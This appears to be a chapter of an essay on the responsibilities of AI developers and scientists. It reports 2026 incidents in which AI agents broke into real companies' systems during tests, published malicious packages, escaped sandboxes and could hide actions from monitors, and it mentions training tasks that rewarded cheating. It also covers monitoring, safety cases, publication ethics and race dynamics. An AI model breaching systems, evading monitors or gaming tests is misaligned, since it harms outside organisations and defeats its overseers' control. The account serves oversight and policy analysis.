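OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that had built the tests.

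In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Both companies failed in four duties, though in different ways:

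| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | A shared internal service had unknown flaws that gave agents a way out | The internet was open, and nobody checked before the tests began |
| Monitoring | The monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these tests | Staff mostly reviewed a sample of records afterwards |
| Scope | Agents had hopeless tasks and no safe way to give up | The instructions did not say which systems were off limits |
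| Notification | The warnings from May did not reach the leaders who needed them | The organisations heard months later, because nobody had noticed |

Once the companies knew what had happened, they told the victims fairly quickly. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection. Anthropic found its incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, except for one that took longer to reach. The delay before the companies knew mattered more, because an engineer who doesn't inspect her bridge can't excuse a late warning by saying that she gave it as soon as she knew.

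In its first account, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It also took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the research model from various points, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. The company admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It had also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and found it only in August while gathering records for METR, which is investigating independently.

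This correction is a good example of meeting the duty to disclose errors, since it made Anthropic's product look worse than the first version had. It also shows that an early report deserves little trust when the company being investigated wrote it. Most of what the public knows about both companies' incidents still comes from the companies. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, have published their own report on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

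### Pausing and restarting

After the July incidents, both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Before work resumed, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research computers and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

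Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It restarted the tests after building a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners must now check that a sandbox is sealed and that every task can be solved. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model told only that there is no internet has no instruction to follow if there is. At the end of August, some of the riskiest training tasks were still on hold pending manual review.

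Anthropic had done something similar without any public incident. Its staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them, and some tasks rewarded cheating. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as faulty, and restored them only after they were repaired. This is how an organisation should respond to a near miss, although some reviewers later dismissed real problems as false alarms.

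OpenAI's safeguards failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research computers. The agents escaped by several routes, which OpenAI closed before restarting. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains that models now train in an offline copy of the resources they need.

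Trying to break the barrier gives much better evidence than inspecting the plans for it. But OpenAI claimed only that its testers had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. On a building site, an independent checker would have inspected such a repair before the crane was used again, but by 22 October METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

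Before OpenAI restored internal access to a model that works for long periods without supervision, it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor running. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. Any restart should have to pass a test like this, but such a test covers only known failures. In July, the agents found a new route one day after testing resumed.

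### What should make a company stop

These pauses began after something had gone wrong. A stopping rule is supposed to halt a project before that happens, and until 2026 Anthropic had the best-known one in the AI industry. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that other companies' policies also set conditions for halting development, but Anthropic's promise was unusually firm.

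In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a critical blog post, adds that no rival had made the same promise and that the American government was pushing for less regulation. The new policy replaces the fixed thresholds with published risk reports and a list of safety aims, which Anthropic calls public goals and not commitments.

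Anthropic's argument is a version of the older chemist's argument to George, and it has some merit. If a rival would build the same system with worse safeguards, a company that paused alone could increase the danger. But a company is under the most pressure to cut corners when its rivals are close, which is when the new policy no longer requires it to stop. A bridge engineer never has to reason like this, because her competitors must meet the same standard. AI companies could get a common standard only by agreement or by law.

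Anthropic has behaved better since February than its revised promise requires. In July it paused tests and training tasks even though its rivals were close. But those pauses lasted only weeks and affected only parts of its work, whereas the old policy might have required it to halt a whole generation of models until the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a different kind of rule. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them.

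A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones until each has evidence behind it. Suppose the claim is that a training run will not harm computers outside the company. The developer might support it with three smaller claims: the agents can't reach the internet, a monitor will notice if they do, and someone will then stop the run in time. The developer could gather evidence for the first by seriously trying to break out, for the second by replaying past incidents, and for the third by holding a surprise drill.

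In July OpenAI would have had trouble with all of these. The sandbox had passed its tests but had unknown flaws, no suitable monitor was running, and when a different alarm went off in June, the people on call let the run continue. A reviewer who had no way to know about the flaws could still have seen that nobody had evidence for the claim about monitoring, and refused to let the run begin.

She would also have to ask whether the safeguards could fail together, as two copies of a model can. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The same mistake would have caused both the model's own restraint and the monitor to fail, so a calculation that treated the two as independent would have made the run look much safer than it was.

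The great advantage of OpenAI's proposal is that the developer has to show that a training run is safe before it continues, as in bridge building. Anthropic's old policy also required the company to have safeguards ready, but only when its models reached certain levels of ability, which are hard to measure. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and treats full safety cases as a goal. It restarted its own training three days after publishing the proposal, and publicly described the evidence for doing so three weeks later. If the people who want a run to continue also decide whether the argument for it is good enough, the rule will stop very few runs.

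OpenAI already has a smaller rule that is more like the foreman's. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, it pages the staff on duty. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, whereas in June it led to the run continuing. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would remove the half-hour wait.

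### Answering for what an AI drafted

Many engineers who never train an AI model will use one to draft a calculation, a drawing or a program. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy on this in July 2024. Tara Hoke, the society's general counsel, quotes the policy as stating that AI "cannot be held accountable" and can't replace an engineer's training, experience and judgement. An engineer who seals a design that an AI drafted is as responsible for it as Gillum was for the walkways.

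Hoke's example of what can go wrong is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. IBM promoted it as drawing on a vast number of patient records, but its trainers relied heavily on invented cases and the opinions of a few doctors at one hospital. In one test, it recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding for a hypothetical patient with a history of severe bleeding. There are no reports that it harmed a real patient, and Hoke credits doctors who compared its advice with their own judgement. They could do this because they knew how to treat cancer. Someone who uses AI to design a kind of structure she couldn't design herself has nothing to compare its answer with, and is working outside her competence even if the draft looks good.

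Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* about over-reliance on AI and gaps in the record of where a result came from. An adequate check of a drafted bridge connection would start with the inputs: the loads, the grade of steel and the edition of the code. The engineer would then follow the weight from the deck down to the ground and work out by hand the force on each critical connection. This takes longer than reading the draft and agreeing with it, but a reader who only looks for mistakes in a neat drawing can easily miss a second rod. If the AI later revises the draft, the engineer has to repeat the check for everything the revision affects.

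Software is harder to check in this way because agents produce so much of it. Suppose an agent proposes ten changes an hour and a careful review of each takes 20 minutes. One programmer can review only three an hour, so either the other seven wait or she approves work she hasn't read. A second AI model can help her decide which changes to read first, but it may miss the same errors as the agent, and it can't be held responsible for them.

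*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on AI agents and draws some practical advice from them for programmers. Teams should keep each change that an agent proposes small enough to review, and record who approved what. They should watch for changes to the tests, since an agent that can edit a test can make faulty code pass it. They should also decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person. An agent that adds a feature may also decide how long the program keeps users' data or whether a blind person can use the new screen. Unless someone has told the agent to ask, the programmer who approves the change may not notice that there was a choice to make.

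## Deciding what to publish or release

The people who produce a result have to decide who else should have it. This is usually easy for a bridge engineer. If she discovers that a common type of connection is weaker than the code assumes, publishing the finding helps every engineer who uses that connection and hardly helps anyone who wants to bring a bridge down. Silence can do harm, as it did with the Citicorp tower, where no outsider could check LeMessurier's figures for 17 years.

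Scientists start from a strong presumption of openness. Other people can find the mistakes in published work. Authors get credit for it, which young researchers need to find jobs. People need to know about a danger to defend against it. Publication also gives a poor laboratory the same knowledge as a rich one with good connections.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his categories, distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without details. There are also attention hazards, where the danger comes from drawing attention to something already public. Removing the methods from a paper reduces a data hazard but not an idea hazard,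 and a public argument over whether to withhold the paper can create an attention hazard.

### Five degrees of openness

Authors have more choices than publishing everything or nothing. The table lists five, from the most open to the least.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs | Can the authors reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Checking, credit, defence and equal access | People who would misuse the result get it too | No |
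| Delay | Time for defenders to prepare, and credit if a journal records the date | Nobody else can check or use the work yet, and a rival may publish first | Yes, until someone else publishes |
| Publication without the methods | A public warning, while the recipe stays private | Others can't repeat the work, and experts may fill the gap themselves | They can add the methods later but can't take back the idea |
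| Sharing with vetted recipients | Checking and defence by people who need the details | Somebody has to choose the recipients, outsiders lose out, and copies may leak | Only partly, since recipients keep what they have learned |
| No publication | Secrecy, if nobody else finds the result | No outside checking, credit or defence | Yes, if someone keeps the records |

Authors who are unsure have a good reason to start with a more closed option, because they can release more later but can't make a public result secret again. They should set a date for reconsidering, because otherwise a temporary delay easily becomes permanent.

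### Szilard's attempt to keep fission quiet

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear chain reactions for more than five years before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses letters, cables and interviews to trace how he tried to keep dangerous results among physicists outside the dictatorships. When Szilard first suggested this in England in 1935, leading physicists there thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

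In January 1939 Leo Szilard learned in New York that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, those could split more atoms, and the result might be a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative. Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and take precautions.

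On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was likely to look for the same neutrons. He said only that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

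Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which determined whether a chain reaction was possible. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a better plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would postpone printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

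Joliot refused. He first replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's neutrons. This was a misunderstanding, since those neutrons were a side effect and too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the error the next day, but Joliot still decided to publish.

His group had better reasons than the press report. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. If a rival broke the agreement, the French could lose the credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community were behind the plan. The group also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they were right about the only kind anyone had then considered.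 Some of these objections would have been much weaker if Fermi or Bohr had signed the cable.

The French estimate, published on 22 April, was between three and four neutrons per split, above the true figure of about 2.5. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. Weart concludes that the publication led to official research programmes in both countries. Without it, they might have begun only a few months later, but with war approaching, that delay could have mattered.

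### How secrecy succeeded in 1940

Szilard did better the following year. He held back his own paper on nuclear reactors, then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the 1939 papers go ahead, now took Szilard's side and asked Fermi to keep the result secret. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong, and gave up on carbon for their reactors. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He is right to be cautious, because even with a working reactor the Germans would have been a long way from a bomb. Still, this is one of the best cases on record for withholding a result.

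Good intentions were not enough, because scientists could withhold a dangerous result only if they recognized the danger. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though he didn't realize it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. Then in June two physicists at Berkeley published an essential step of the same route, because they hadn't connected their work with fission.

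After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated the others privately. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The government took no part. By then France was falling, and even physicists who had opposed secrecy felt they were practically at war. Breit's plan also answered two of Joliot's objections, because it protected the authors' credit and came from someone with a position in the National Academy of Sciences.

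### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people it was known to have infected, but it didn't pass from person to person. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. American officials then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for its opinion, but the board had no legal power to stop or change a publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

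In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the papers only if they left out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that members thought the possible benefits, such as better vaccines and monitoring of birds, didn't justify the risk of misuse. They also worried, though less, about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work. Scientists with a legitimate need would still get the full details.

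Fouchier wanted to publish everything. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he argued that countries with bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for so they could stamp out an outbreak quickly, and that terrorists had far easier options. His argument about outbreaks strongly supports giving the details to the people who monitor the virus, but it doesn't show that everyone else should have them. His point about terrorists is also reasonable, but it doesn't apply to accidents or to a state with good laboratories.

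In February 2012, at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The American government then asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers, which gave more information on how easily the viruses spread. In March the board voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12–6 to publish the other.

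Members had come to think that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, which is a good reason to change a recommendation. But one member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was also no good international way to pass the details to the people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to take on the job. The board had recommended sharing with vetted recipients before anyone had arranged to vet them. Fouchier had also announced his result at a conference the previous September, so the board could still protect the data but not the idea.

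### The American rules now

Few good options remain by the time a dangerous paper reaches a journal. American officials have since put most of their effort into deciding which research to fund. In 2013 the health department set criteria that this kind of H5N1 research had to meet to be funded, including that the researchers expected to share the results widely. Under that rule, the government should not pay for a project whose results would be too dangerous to publish.

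The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, is much stricter. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could significantly harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways. An independent body must review borderline proposals before an agency can fund them. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. Wain-Hobson (2026) supports the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad and that stopping all such work would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

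The ban doesn't cover research that receives no federal money. Institutions that take federal funds for other work must report privately funded projects of this kind each year, while institutions that take no federal funds are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require legislation. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write detailed guidance. Until that guidance is in place, an earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work continues.

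The policy is surprisingly mild on publication, suggesting only that journals "consider" setting up review procedures. A federally funded scientist whose experiment unexpectedly appears to fall under the ban must stop at once and notify her institution and funder within 24 hours. She and the journal would still have to decide what to do with the result.

### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous information tends to come out even when every laboratory means well, because only one of them has to release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction in which bidders honestly estimate a painting's value and the winner is often someone who guessed too high. Similarly, when many groups could release a result, the group most in favor of releasing it decides for everyone.

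Suppose 20 careful, unselfish groups have the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that none of them errs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 64%. With five groups, it would be about 23%.

Real groups don't judge independently, because they read the same papers and consult the same experts. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 5%. For a case in between, suppose there is a 10% chance that a misleading argument has spread through the field. If it has, each group has a 32% chance of misjudging. Otherwise each has a 2% chance. Any one group is still wrong 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02), but the chance that at least one releases the result is about 40%.

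Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, and they describe several ways to do this. Groups can pool their evidence, although sharing it may itself be dangerous. A group can also require a larger benefit before release, by asking how good the release would look if every other group had decided against it. In one version of their model, where errors are as large as the typical differences in true value, each of two groups should act only if its estimate of the net benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four groups, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

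Finally, a group can keep its own opinion but defer to the others in how it acts. It can follow the law, hold a majority vote, or, if holding a vote would reveal too much, guess how one would go. If the 20 groups make errors independently, the chance that most of them are wrong is about one in two billion. If they all think alike, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single group. Correlated judgements therefore weaken both the curse and its remedy, and a vote helps most when it includes people who would make different mistakes.

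Deferring to the group can also suppress disclosures that people badly need. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most other people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and concede that, judged by history, it isn't clear their principle would have done more good than harm. But they add that people may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, that a vote could include outsiders affected by the decision, and that scholars in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, makes their concession about history its main argument.

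Letting outsiders vote is the best of these replies, because people who would be embarrassed by a disclosure are poor judges of whether it is in the public interest. Deference makes much more sense for a scientist who is deciding whether to publish the recipe for a pathogen than it did for Ellsberg. He revealed what officials had hidden from citizens who were entitled to know it, while the recipe would give every reader a new way to do harm. The scientist can usually warn the public about the danger without including the recipe.

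### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only a paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

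Many researchers complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's claims, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Others set out to copy the model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that he had done so and would publish his version. After talking to OpenAI and others he held it back, partly because he didn't want to set a precedent for overriding developers who tried to be careful. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, so Leahy's restraint delayed the release of a copy by less than two months.

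GPT-2 seems harmless by today's standards, and the delay probably prevented little harm. It was still sensible, since nobody could be sure of that in February and outsiders had to wait only nine months. Staged release also lets a developer see how people use a weaker version before deciding whether to release a stronger one, though this works only if she watches for misuse and is willing to stop.

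### Open weights

A developer who releases a model's weights can't take them back. Before the release, she can filter requests, monitor for misuse, repair faults and close accounts. Afterwards, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model unobserved and train it further, which is usually a cheap way to remove its refusals.

Open weights also have serious benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to a company. Researchers can study how the model works, which many safety researchers could otherwise do only by taking a job at a large AI company. Nobody can cut off users in a poor country, and a few firms can't decide what everyone may ask. The American government endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, partly because it wanted other countries to build on American ones.

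Supporters also say that a release adds little danger if similar models are already available. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. After that, an American company could prevent little misuse by keeping a similar model closed. The argument is sound for a model no more capable than those already public, but weaker for one that is slightly better. If each developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last, the total increase can become large without anyone having judged it acceptable.

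In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Every developer who plans to release weights should run a similar test, because users can train a released model to drop its safeguards. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and people can find better ways of using a model for years after its release. Developers therefore need some margin between the danger they measure and the level they would consider unacceptable.

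### Models that can find security flaws

By 2026 companies were also restricting access to models with strong cyber capabilities. A model that finds software flaws can help both defenders who want to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them. Giving vetted defenders access first lets them start fixing flaws before attackers have anything as good.

The value of this head start depends on how long it lasts and how fast defenders work. Suppose the model finds 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix a fifth of the remaining ones each month. If attackers get an equally good model after two months, 640 flaws are still open. After six months, about 260 are. The head start does little good if the fixes never reach the people who run the software.

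AI companies are in a better position than the biosecurity board was in 2012, because they can vet users themselves and later withdraw access to a model that runs on their own computers. The drawback is that a private company decides who can use the model to defend themselves. Large banks and software firms can easily prove who they are, but a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of businesses rely on may find it harder. Under a fair scheme, the company would publish its criteria, let people appeal, and share software fixes with those it turns away.

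The unilateralist's curse applies here too, since one developer who releases comparable weights ends the head start for everyone. Developers also rely on similar tests, so they may all make the same mistake. An outside evaluator who uses different methods would add more protection than another company's agreement. Restricting release does not prevent harm that starts inside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

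### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some research intended to make AI safer also makes it more powerful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. The method could teach goals that nobody could write down as a formula. It later helped turn erratic text generators into ChatGPT and its competitors, and these products attracted enormous investment. This history lends some support to Remmelt Ellen's complaint that safety research helps companies sell their models.

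Keeping such a method secret has an unusual drawback, because a safety technique known to only one company makes only that company's models safer, while the public is exposed to every company's models. Sharing it only with vetted recipients doesn't solve the problem, because the people who most need the technique work at the companies that would use it to build stronger models.

The author can still ask which effect depends more on her publishing. If companies would soon find the commercial benefit themselves, withholding the work mainly delays the safety benefit, so she should publish. If the method would make models much more capable and its use for safety is speculative, she should hold it back and seek advice from people with no stake in it. Many papers can also be published in part. A researcher with a test for whether a model deceives its developers can publish the results and the general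 approach and keep the exact questions private. Otherwise the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass the test without being any more honest.

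## Agreeing with others to slow or stop research

A scientist or company that gives up dangerous research alone may prevent little harm, because others can carry on with it. A design standard solves this problem for bridge engineers by restricting every firm equally. Without such a standard, people who want to slow down need their rivals to agree. Together they may settle on a slower pace or a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to a line of research.

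To be effective, the agreement must define the forbidden research clearly enough that everyone can tell whether a given experiment is allowed. It must also include everyone who could soon do that research. The parties need a way to check on each other, a response to cheating, and a condition for starting again.

### Why developers race when neither wants to

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. In the table, the first number in each cell is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

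| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, which game theorists call a stag hunt, both developers like a joint slowdown best. But a developer who slows down alone gets 0, so each has to judge how likely the other is to keep its word. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is better only if p is more than two-thirds, so two developers who each think the other has a 50% chance of slowing down will race.

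Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes the whole market. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing even if it is sure B will slow down, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2 when it could have had 4.

Verification helps in both games, but in different ways. In the stag hunt, A only needs reassurance, so an inspector who raises its confidence in B from 50% to 80% is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it trusted B completely, so inspection helps only if B can respond to cheating. Suppose B goes back to racing as soon as it catches A, leaving A with a payoff of 2. If d is the chance of catching A before it gains the full benefit of cheating, then cheating is worth 5 − 3d on average. When d is more than one-third, that is less than the payoff of 4 from cooperating.

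An agreement to slow down is harder to sustain with more rivals. Suppose one racing rival is enough to spoil the slowdown, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that they all do is 73% with three rivals, above the two-thirds needed in the stag hunt, but 66% with four, just below it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the AI companies in a prisoner's dilemma. I expect the game they are in depends on what their leaders believe. Someone who thinks a race might kill everyone, including the winner, is in a stag hunt, because they gain little by winning the race. If they think the danger is exaggerated, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

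### The halt on recombinant DNA

Biologists have agreed among themselves to stop research at least once. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned to ask what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

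Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. With it, many laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had put off. Scientists who heard about the method at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked them. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked for official guidelines and an international meeting. They couldn't enforce the request to hold off, but as far as is known, everybody complied.

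About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the halted research. They replaced the halt with containment levels. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the better sealed the laboratory had to be, and for riskier work researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained banned. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

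Critics objected that the organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Most people in the room also wanted to get back to work, which gave them a conflict of interest in deciding when it was safe to do so. The narrow agenda probably helped them agree in under four days, since nobody could have settled the ethics of altering human beings in that time. But it was also a reason to hold another meeting with different people. Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that involving other people was feasible. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier experiments at local universities while a panel of ordinary residents studied them. The panel then let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

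### Mirror life

A more recent warning, about mirror life, came long before anyone could create it. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Their proteins are built from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would have all of this reversed.

Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extremely dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in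 check. A mirror bacterium might escape them all, infect people, animals and plants, and spread without limit. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away. They did not want to restrict research on single mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Support for this position grew quickly. In February 2025, fifty years after the first Asilomar meeting, participants in another meeting there drew up a statement against creating mirror life. Scientists discussed the issue again that year in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. Neither the statement nor the recommendation is binding. Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. A mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, could make useful drugs cheaply, but it would also be a large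 step towards a mirror cell. Some chemists working on such molecules think the danger is too remote to justify limiting this work.

### How AI compares

Both groups of biologists belonged to small fields whose leaders knew each other. In 1974 most of them worked at universities, and little money was at stake. Berg said in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder now that so many biologists work for companies. Few developers can train the most capable AI models, which should make agreement easier. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its new shareholders expect it to grow.

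The biologists also had a clear boundary. A researcher in 1974 knew whether she was putting a toxin gene into a bacterium, and researchers can tell whether a mirror cell divides. AI models improve gradually, and no single step is obviously the dangerous one. Instead of limiting capability, an agreement could forbid a particular activity, such as using a new model to help build the next one, which is closer to what Berg's group did.

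A university biologist in 1974 also had little to gain by cheating, because she wanted to publish her results, and publishing them would have exposed her. An AI company can profit from a model without telling anyone that it exists, so AI needs inspectors, which the biologists could do without. It helps that, as in both precedents, some of the people asking for restraint in AI are the ones who would have to stop.

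### The employees' letter

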